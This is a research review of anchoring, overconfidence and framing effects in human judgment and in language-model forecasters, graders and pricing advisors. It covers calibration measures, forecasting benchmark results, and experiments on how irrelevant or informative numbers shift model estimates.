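# Anchoring, overconfidence and framing effects in AI forecasters and advisors

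## What are anchoring, overconfidence and framing, and how are they measured?

Anchoring, overconfidence and framing effects are three systematic errors in human judgment. Anchoring shifts people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. People are also usually overconfident, meaning they are surer of their answers than their record justifies. Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words. Most of the classic experiments date from the 1970s and early 1980s, and decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, have looked for remedies since. Large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of human writing, may have picked up the same errors. They now produce probabilities for elections, wars and interest rates, and give advice on money and health. Testing them for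 these errors requires exact definitions, which come from the experiments on people.

### Three experiments on people

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

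An anchor is a number shown to a judge before the judge makes an estimate. In the wheel experiment, the number from the wheel was an irrelevant anchor because it carried no information about the answer. Subjects who moved their estimates toward it violated the standard that an estimate should respond only to evidence. A market price or an expert's estimate is an informative anchor, so moving toward it can be right.

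Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which people are right less often than their stated probabilities imply. If they were well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they gave a 70% probability would be right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave people 500 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The subjects chose an answer to each question and wrote down the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that it was right. The twelve subjects without training were 74.1% confident on average and got 68.4% right. They claimed complete certainty on 22.4% of the questions and were right on 85% of those.

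The size of this gap, about six points, depends heavily on the questions. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were 68% confident and 53% correct, barely better than chance. On the easier half of the 500 questions in the 1980 study, however, ten of the twelve untrained subjects were underconfident. Overconfidence therefore depends on both the person and the questions, so comparing two forecasters means little unless they face questions of similar difficulty. The 1980 study also included eight people who worked on probability judgment and knew the literature on overconfidence. They averaged 68.2% confidence and 75.0% correct, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that they had overcorrected.

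Overprecision is closely related to overconfidence and occurs when people are asked for ranges instead of single answers and give ranges that are too narrow. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgments in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside the range 32% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if their confidence had been accurate.

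The standard experiment on framing is the Asian disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Subjects choose between two programs to combat a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In one wording, Program A saves 200 people for certain, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people given this wording, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same two programs described in terms of deaths, where either 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

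A reasonable person may prefer either the certain option or the gamble, so the mistake is switching between them when only the description changes. Standard decision theory assumes that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice, a requirement called invariance. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe this theory as a model of an idealized decision maker, not of real people.

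A researcher can demonstrate anchoring or framing without knowing the right answer, by giving two groups different numbers or different wordings and comparing their answers. Measuring calibration, however, requires knowing the outcomes of many forecasts. Plous says it takes hundreds of judgments, because a single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated.

### The measures

The anchoring index measures how strongly anchors affect estimates. It is the difference between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. Suppose one group sees 100 and estimates 180, while another sees 400 and estimates 240. The index is (240 − 180) / (400 − 100) = 60/300 = 0.2. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if people adopt the anchors as their estimates. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

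The index doesn't show what the estimates would have been without an anchor, so finding each anchor's separate effect requires a control group that sees no number. If that group also answered 180, as the low-anchor group did, then only the high anchor shifted the estimates. The index also doesn't measure accuracy, since both estimates may be close to the truth or far from it.

For confidence, take a forecaster who answers five yes-or-no questions and attaches to each answer a probability that it is right.

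| Stated probability | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers: 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

Expected calibration error groups answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. At 0.9 confidence, the forecaster got one of two answers right, a gap of 0.40. At 0.6, it got two of three right, a gap of 0.067. The weighted average is (2/5 × 0.40) + (3/5 × 0.067) = 0.20. This is higher than the plain overconfidence figure of 0.12, where the forecaster's slight underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancels its large overconfidence at 0.9.

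Because expected calibration error ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used a squared version of the measure, and their untrained subjects (0.0118) and experts (0.0100) did not differ significantly on it, although one group was overconfident and the other underconfident. Expected calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all five answers in the example into a single bin lowers it from 0.20 to 0.12.

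The Brier score is the average of the last column, 1.50/5 = 0.30, and lower is better. This forecaster did worse than someone who said 50% every time, which would score 0.25. A major strength of the Brier score is that it rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

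As Plous notes, a Brier score has three parts, and calibration is only one of them. In the example, miscalibration adds 0.067. The uncertainty of the questions adds 0.240, which is the share right times the share wrong (0.6 × 0.4). Resolution, the extent to which accuracy differed between the more and less confident answers, subtracts 0.007, so the total is again 0.30. A forecaster who gives the long-run average on every question has perfect calibration but no resolution, so the forecasts can't help anyone tell one case from another.

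Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a sense of scale. It compared forecasts for 16 races on the eve of the US election. Superforecasters are people whom Good Judgment, a forecasting company, selects for an exceptional record. Assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska, they scored 0.086, against 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The title's claim is based on this difference of 0.015.

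### What a model's probability is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. When someone asks it for a forecast and it writes "70%", that figure is an elicited probability, a piece of text like the rest of the answer. It can differ from the probability the model assigned internally to the word "yes". Research on calibration uses both, while forecasting tournaments score the elicited probability.

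A finding about one type of model may not hold for another, because each stage of training can change how a model expresses confidence. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers train it further to follow requests and please users, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use in chat. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

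The forecasting platform Metaculus runs many models on the same simple prompt. Each model receives the question, the exact criteria for settling it, and a summary of recent news. It must then state how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes", and end with the line "Probability: ZZ%". In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus ran two of the models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, both with and without a high reasoning setting. Both scored better on average with the high setting (8.94 points against 6.20, and 8.62 against 6.47, respectively), though the intervals around these averages overlap.

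Competitive systems do more than this. The company Cassi AI has a model break a question into sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves current information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning and produces the final figure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude trailed the specialised systems by only about six months. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

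### How accurate the forecasters are

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the Institute's continuously updated test, mixes questions that a program generates from databases, such as economic series and share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. Epoch AI points out that the answers cannot have leaked into the training data, because nobody knows the outcomes when the models make their forecasts. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entries and, on the platform questions, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

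"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim here, because the Institute failed to reject equal accuracy (p = 0.41 for Cassi, between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind), which does not prove that no difference exists. The Institute noted that many intervals overlap substantially. It also noted that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

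Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human baseline is a snapshot from July 2024 of individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also objected that some of the supposed judgment calls, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database. Another problem is that entrants see the market price on market questions, and *The copier line* counts 442 of 527 forecasters who scored worse than that price. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and has an interest in the outcome, but its objection to the baseline is sound, and the Institute concedes most of it. The remedy would be new human forecasts on current questions. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but the results had apparently not appeared by early December.

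FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament series, avoids the stale baseline because professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would very probably differ by at least that much by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment's remark that they had won every season "by a large margin" was therefore out of date by the end of the year. The best individual professionals still had an edge, taking the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone together.

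So the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions of this sort, but they may still be biased. By the formula above, a forecaster who reports q when the true probability is p adds only (q − p)² to its expected Brier score. If an irrelevant number moves a forecast from a correct 30% to 40%, the expected score rises by 0.01, which is less than the gap between the superforecasters and Polymarket on the Senate races. When a system combines several models, errors in different directions can also offset each other, which makes them harder to detect.

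A good overall score can also hide a consistent error in one field. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it solved one. Some experts doubt that this is a real pattern.

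More basically, accuracy tests are not designed to detect anchoring or framing. They score each question in only one wording, and they don't insert a random number into half the prompts to see whether the answers change. They are even less suited to testing advice. If someone asks a model to choose between two programs for fighting a disease, no later event will prove the recommendation right or wrong, and the only way to detect a framing effect is to present the same choice again in different words.

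## Do irrelevant numbers in a prompt shift a model's estimates?

Irrelevant numbers shift the estimates of many language models, but the size of the effect varies widely. Researchers have adapted the wheel of fortune experiment to measure it in language models. In one recent experiment, a small open model came close to copying whatever random number was in its prompt, while the estimates of several larger models hardly changed.

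### One test from prompt to score

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions with numerical answers and set two anchors for each, one at 1.5 times the true answer and one at the true answer divided by 1.5. If the true answer is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. The model receives each question several times, always in a fresh conversation. The first version has no anchor and gives a baseline. The second presents 900 as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and the model must say whether the true answer is higher or lower before giving an estimate. The third does the same with 400. The model must write its estimate as a single number on the last line so that a program can read it.

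The comparison question makes the model process the number, as it did with Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. Stating that the number is random is just as important, because otherwise a model could reasonably treat the number as a hint from the person asking.

Suppose the model estimates 580 with no anchor, 660 after the high anchor of 900 and 540 after the low anchor of 400. The high anchor raised the estimate by 80 and the low anchor lowered it by 40. The ordinary anchoring index is (660 − 540) / (900 − 400) = 0.24. Jhang uses logarithms, which gives ln(660/540) / ln(900/400) = 0.25. Logarithms compare ratios, so a question with an answer in the millions counts the same as one with an answer in the dozens. The high anchor is always about 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 1 means the estimates differ by the same factor, and an index of 0 means they don't differ.

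### How large the effect is

Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran with its reasoning mode switched off, had an average index of 0.946. Its estimates after the high anchors were typically about 2.15 times its estimates after the low ones. The index for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open reasoning model from OpenAI, was 0.039, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Jhang found no statistically significant anchoring in Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, but a test with 50 questions can miss a small effect. Qwen3-8B differs from the others in both size and reasoning, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

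Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested more models, all of them now old. Sixty questions in their set, SynAnchors, use the higher-or-lower format. One asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The prompt doesn't describe 2,500 as random. The other forty questions begin with an irrelevant sentence, such as a report that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then ask for an unrelated quantity, such as the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

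Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. A slot-machine question counted if the stray sentence changed the answers significantly and the average change was more than 20%. These are the results for six of the eleven models in the March 2026 revision of the paper:

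| Model | Average index, higher-or-lower questions | Higher-or-lower questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

In comparable experiments on people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Six of the eleven models were in or slightly above that range, and the three strongest were below it. Plainly irrelevant numbers had much less effect on the strong models. For Qwen3-235B, only two of the forty slot-machine questions counted as anchored.

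Both measures can overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor counts as much as one that moves toward it. Their slot-machine measure records how much the answers change in either direction when the stray sentence appears, without using the anchor's value, and ordinary variation between repeated answers increases it. Jhang checked the 60 higher-or-lower questions for reuse and found only 36 suitable. Nineteen had no factual answer because they asked about matters such as preferences or pay.

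Other studies find that models' estimates consistently shift toward numbers in the prompt, but they use numbers that a model might have good reason to follow. Lou and Sun (*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024) compared three OpenAI models' answers after high and low hints, and only 11 of 162 differences went against the hints. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, 2025) instructed the selling model in simulated price negotiations to use anchoring and found that it influenced the outcome, as it does with people. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into the prompt in several ways.

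### Why questions with known answers hide anchoring

A model that is shown 549 or 244 and then asked how many days are in a leap year will answer 366 either way. Its anchoring index is zero, but we can't infer from this how it estimates a quantity it is unsure of. The wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates because few of them knew how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.

Jhang checked for this problem with a separate set of ten trial questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang ran at two reasoning settings, answered too many of them correctly, so Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed the check, so their small indices are better evidence of resistance to anchoring than GPT-6.1 Sol's small index, which may just reflect good factual knowledge.

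The problem gets worse as models improve. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models of the time could not answer from memory, but later models may well be able to. Questions about the future would avoid this, since their outcomes cannot be in any model's training data. None of these experiments used such questions, so a low index on factual questions may not carry over to a forecast about an election or a war.

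### Earlier scores and models that grade

Developers often use language models to grade text, including the output of other models, and an earlier score can easily remain in the prompt when a model grades a revised version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models grade the same 20 texts of decent quality in every condition, on a scale from 0 to 5 where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt included metadata that described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a fail and carried no information about the text.

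The metadata led seven of the eight models to give lower grades. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change. The share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed was 22 percentage points lower with the metadata.

This doesn't show that the number caused the drop, because the experiment tested the whole block of metadata, and a grader might mark a text down for being a second or third attempt. Another condition mentioned only that the text was a revision, but it left out the attempt number as well as the score and had a different layout, so comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say a clean test would need a matching block containing an irrelevant number.

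Two smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 compared prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. On a piece of creative writing, the average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the metadata appeared, but the size of the prior score made almost no difference. An anchor of 1.0 should pull the grade down further than one of 3.9, so it seems more likely that any failing score served as a sign that something was wrong with the text. On a summary, however, the grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, an anchoring index of 0.27. Each experiment used only one text, so we can't tell which result is typical.

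An earlier verdict can also stop a model from correcting mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had put in the wrong compliance category. It corrected 21.6% of them without the old label and 11.3% when the metadata included it. The graders had no information showing that a prior score was random or a prior label wrong, so giving it some weight was not obviously a mistake.

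### What makes a model susceptible

The SynAnchors results suggest that larger models and reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring, but the models tested come from different developers and differ in many other ways. Size doesn't explain the grading results. Within the Llama family, the 3-billion-parameter model lowered its grades by 0.25 points, while the grades from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models barely changed.

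A model's certainty explains more of the shift. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) measured the probabilities that six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned internally to nine possible answers. One question asked how old Gandhi was when he died. The models saw it either by itself or after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. Owusu and Feldman defined certainty as the highest probability a model gave any answer without an anchor, then measured how much probability moved between answers when the anchor was added.

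The more certain a model was, the less the anchor moved its probabilities, with about four percentage points less movement for each standard deviation increase in certainty. The accuracy of the original answer made no significant difference.

Part of this protection is arithmetic. Models score each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities, and the same change in scores has less effect on the probabilities when one answer dominates. With two possible answers, a change in scores that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would, if reversed, lower one of 95% only to 87%. An anchor could therefore change the scores equally on every question and still shift the probabilities mainly where the model was unsure.

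Certainty would also explain the results of a pricing experiment, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, which found an anchoring index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models it tested gave exactly the same price in every run, whichever anchor they saw. A check for known answers, like Jhang's, should therefore also exclude questions on which a model is firmly wrong, since those can't reveal anchoring either. Resistance to anchors is not a reliable sign of a good forecaster, because an overconfident model will resist them too.

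The evidence on post-training, the training that follows initial text prediction, is mixed. Owusu and Feldman compared base models with instruction-tuned models and with distilled models, which are trained on the output of a stronger model (here the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1). When they pooled the models of each type, certainty clearly predicted resistance in the instruction-tuned and distilled models but hardly at all in the base models. Within each of the two base models, however, the link was present, though weak in one. Post-training may therefore have made certainty more comparable across models without creating its protective effect.

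High anchors also moved the probabilities more than low ones did. In the instruction-tuned models, a low anchor moved the average answer in the expected direction on only 50 to 64% of questions, little better than chance, so some of the movement in those models was not anchoring. The comparison prompt had no slot-machine sentence, so the sentence itself may have changed the answers, whatever number it contained.

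### The anchor's path through the network

A later study by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, avoided that problem by keeping the sentence in the comparison prompt but replacing the number with a string of Xs. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama on 100 multiple-choice questions. Low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it in all four models. Instruction tuning did not remove the bias, and in three of the four comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the instruction-tuned one moved further.

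The study mainly aimed to find which parts of a network carry the anchor's influence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with many components that pass information to later ones. The researchers measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded that of the answer matching the anchor, and ranked the connections between components by how much each contributed to the change in this gap when the anchor appeared.

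To check the ranking, the researchers ran the prompt without a number, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and replaced everything else with its values from the run with the anchor. If the top-ranked connections carry the anchor's influence, the answer should stay close to the answer without a number, and it did. The best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, averaged over selections of different sizes, on a scale where 1 means full recovery.

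Low and high anchors acted through much the same paths. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected for one direction worked almost as well for the other. Paths transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. In Qwen with low anchors, the top 5% of the base model's own connections recovered 92% of the gap, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A repair to these paths might therefore stop working after further training.

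Huang and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on Llama-3.1-8B with ten questions. They found that the anchor mattered only before the middle layers and concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect. The newer study's results for Llama match theirs, but in Qwen the anchor's influence was mostly in the middle and later layers, so anchoring isn't shallow in all language models.

Both studies show which paths carry the anchor's influence, at least in small models, but not why training produced those paths.

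### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that any model that reads text in sequence must be subject to anchoring. Such a model uses a mechanism called attention to mix information from earlier words into its internal representations of later ones. If an anchor comes before a question, some of the anchor's information enters the representation of the question. They conclude that the answer must also carry information about the anchor. They estimate a minimum of 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical model by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and by 2 nats.

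The last step of the proof doesn't work, because information can reach an intermediate stage of a computation without affecting the result. A model that reads text in the usual way but whose final layer always outputs "7" satisfies the assumptions of the theorem, yet its answers carry no information about the anchor.

The figure of 3.2 nats can't be a minimum either. In Wu and colleagues' own experiment, each question had two possible anchors, one high and one low, so an answer can reveal at most which one the model saw. That is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Also, anchoring means that an answer moves toward a number, and an answer can depend on a number without moving toward it.

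Their data are more useful than the theorem. They ran 200 trials, built from 20 estimation questions, on each of 12 models from around the time of GPT-4, and varied the anchor's position in an eight-sentence passage. The six models with published results had anchoring rates between 38% and 51%, and the effect was weaker when the anchor came later. Anchoring was therefore common in these models, but the results don't show that it is inevitable.

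It is reasonable to make the weaker claim that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that an irrelevant number will have exactly no effect. The effect can still be negligible. In Jhang's experiment, gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04 and Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95. Both models read text in sequence, so sequential reading doesn't explain the difference.

### Does similar behaviour mean a human-like process?

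Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring in people. In the first, people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate, but stop too soon. In the second, the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so someone who has just considered a high number thinks of reasons for a high answer. Either process could have a counterpart in a language model. Owusu and Feldman point out that models, like people, are more susceptible to anchoring when they are unsure.

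But very simple systems show the same behaviour. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, old models, including GPT-2 from 2019, by computing the probability each assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The questions resembled the one about African countries in the United Nations, but the main results excluded that question because it may have been in the models' training data. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the expected answer in most cases, typically by about 7 percentage points. That is an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people in the wheel of fortune experiment, though the human figure comes from a single question.

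Numbers close to a question in ordinary writing are often relevant to the answer, and a model trained to predict text may learn to use them. This is a simpler explanation for anchoring in GPT-2 than the idea that it adjusts an estimate and stops too soon, which seems unlikely. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that the models share the human process. In GPT-Neo, one of the models studied, the expected answer usually rose with the anchor even though the anchor's measured contribution to the answers' probabilities fell.

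Wu and colleagues offer the most direct argument for a common cause. They used their model of sequential processing to predict that people would respond more strongly to an anchor that came before some background information than to one that came after it, by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations. In an experiment with 289 people, they report a difference of 0.52. However, the averages they give for the two groups, 0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, imply a difference of about 0.79 standard deviations, well outside the predicted range. The experiment suggests that the order of information matters for people, but it doesn't support the numerical prediction. Wu and colleagues also note that human memory works differently from attention in a language model.

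Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which might show signs of adjustment from an anchor. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where its answers were anchored. The model may have started from the anchor, but the anchor could also have affected the answer and the written reasoning independently. A better test would remove the anchor from the written reasoning and see whether the estimate changed.

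## When is moving toward a supplied number a mistake?

Moving toward a supplied number is a mistake when the estimate moves by more or less than the number's reliability justifies. If the number is random, any movement is too much. But market prices and many suggestions from users are informative, and a model that ignored them would often do worse. To judge how a model responds to such anchors, we need some idea of how much weight they deserve.

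### How much weight a number deserves

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening and then sees a market price of 60%. Suppose also that both numbers are unbiased estimates of the same probability, that their errors are independent, and that the price is four times as precise, meaning its errors have a quarter of the variance. The best average weights each estimate in proportion to its precision, so the forecaster's own estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the price gets 0.8. The forecaster should therefore move to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54%.

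If the price has an error variance of 1 and the forecaster's own estimate has one of 4, an average that gives the forecaster's estimate a weight of w has an error variance of 4w² + (1 − w)². This is lowest at w = 0.2, where it is 0.8, compared with 1 for copying the price and 4 for ignoring it. Answering 45%, halfway between the two, gives 1.25, which is worse than copying the price.

The result depends on the errors being independent. A forecaster who reads the same news as the traders will tend to make the same errors. With these variances, once the correlation between the errors reaches 0.5, the best policy is to copy the price and give the forecaster's own view no weight.

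The anchoring index measures how much weight a judge gives a number. If the price had been 40% instead of 60%, the same rule would have given 38% instead of 54%, for an index of (54 − 38) / (60 − 40) = 0.8. The right index is therefore 0.8 for this price, but it is 0 for a random number. An index of 0.4 would mean strong anchoring if the number came from a wheel of fortune, but too little weight on this market price.

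### Market prices on ForecastBench

For half the questions in each round, ForecastBench shows its entrants a market price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. *The copier line*, a post from August 2026, calculates how well an entrant would have done by submitting that price.

ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. It also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The price helped the models a great deal, but on balance their departures from it made their forecasts worse. Either they gave the price too little weight or they added noise to it.

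The 442 of 527 entries mentioned earlier did worse than the market by a statistically significant margin, even after a correction for multiple tests. The test compared them with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, because ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting that price's squared error. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt, although the post describes it as the one the forecasters saw. It is also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the 3,175 questions where both prices are known. For the price in the prompt, the post reports that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than a forecaster that copied it. That count involves no significance test, so some of the 204 may have fallen short by chance.

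Some models seem to copy the prices they are given. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched 26 of 122 exactly. Among the anonymous outside entries, one had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. But *The copier line* warns that resemblance to a price doesn't reveal how a model produced its forecast. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, and they may have looked up a live price. Half of the questions also had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which makes agreement easy.

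Copying a supplied number is a mistake only if the forecaster had information that the number lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured this by predicting outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and a model's forecast together. If adding the forecast improves the predictions, the forecast contains information that the price lacks. This can happen even when the forecast is less accurate than the price, as with the 30% estimate in the example above.

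Across 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, the frontier models that ForecastBench runs added about 0.001 nats per question. That raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or roughly 9%, though this figure comes from a single round in 2024. Research systems submitted by outside teams did slightly better than the models ForecastBench runs, but Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems itself, calls that result fragile.

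The best evidence that an AI system can improve on the market price comes from Cassi's May 2026 entry. Its adjusted Brier score was 0.022 better than that of the newer market price (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Neither result is significant after correction for all 527 tests. *The copier line* argues that no correction is needed, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters' median before the analysis. However, the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi for its high ranking on the same leaderboard, so the uncorrected p-value still makes Cassi's result look stronger than it is.

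An ordinary model with a simple prompt should therefore give a liquid market price nearly all the weight. On these questions, the baseline models moved too little toward the price. A system like Cassi's may have information that the price doesn't reflect, in which case combining its forecast with the price could be more accurate than either one alone.

### A user's suggested price

Advice is harder to judge because often no later event shows the right answer. We can still check whether a model gives more weight to better sources and gives the same information the same weight each time.

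In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to act as pricing strategists and set a launch price for a T-shirt. The shirt cost $12 to make, and prices in its category ran from $40 to $95. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97. In other runs, the request included a sentence such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price."

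We can calculate an anchoring index for each source from the study's averages. The table compares suggestions about 20% below and above each model's usual price, which were $52 and $78 for Claude and $47 and $70 for GPT.

| Source of the suggestion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
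| Manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Unnamed earlier analysis | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both models gave McKinsey more weight than an intern, and Claude gave it about twice as much as the intern. This seems sensible, though nobody knows whether 0.63 is the right weight for McKinsey's opinion of a T-shirt. The weight on "a previous analysis" is harder to defend, because it nearly matched McKinsey's although the models had no information about who had done the analysis or how.

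Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that the source of a suggested price affects GPT mainly when the suggestion matches the price GPT would have chosen anyway. This fits the results for a suggestion of $70, which raised GPT's average price by about $11 whatever the source, but not the results for $47, which lowered the average by $0.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.60 when it came from McKinsey.

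The models' responses also depended on whether a suggestion was plausible. A suggested price of $10, which is below cost, lowered Claude's average by only $0.91, and an absurd $1,000 raised it by $0.48. GPT's average moved by a little over $5 in each case, a tiny fraction of the distance to $1,000.

In a further test, the researchers made the product brief vaguer or left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. They note that this didn't make the models more resistant to suggestions, but by the weighting rule, a less informed adviser should rely more on other people. The averages suggest that both models did so, with the overall index rising from 0.45 to about 0.5 for Claude and from 0.69 to between 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT.

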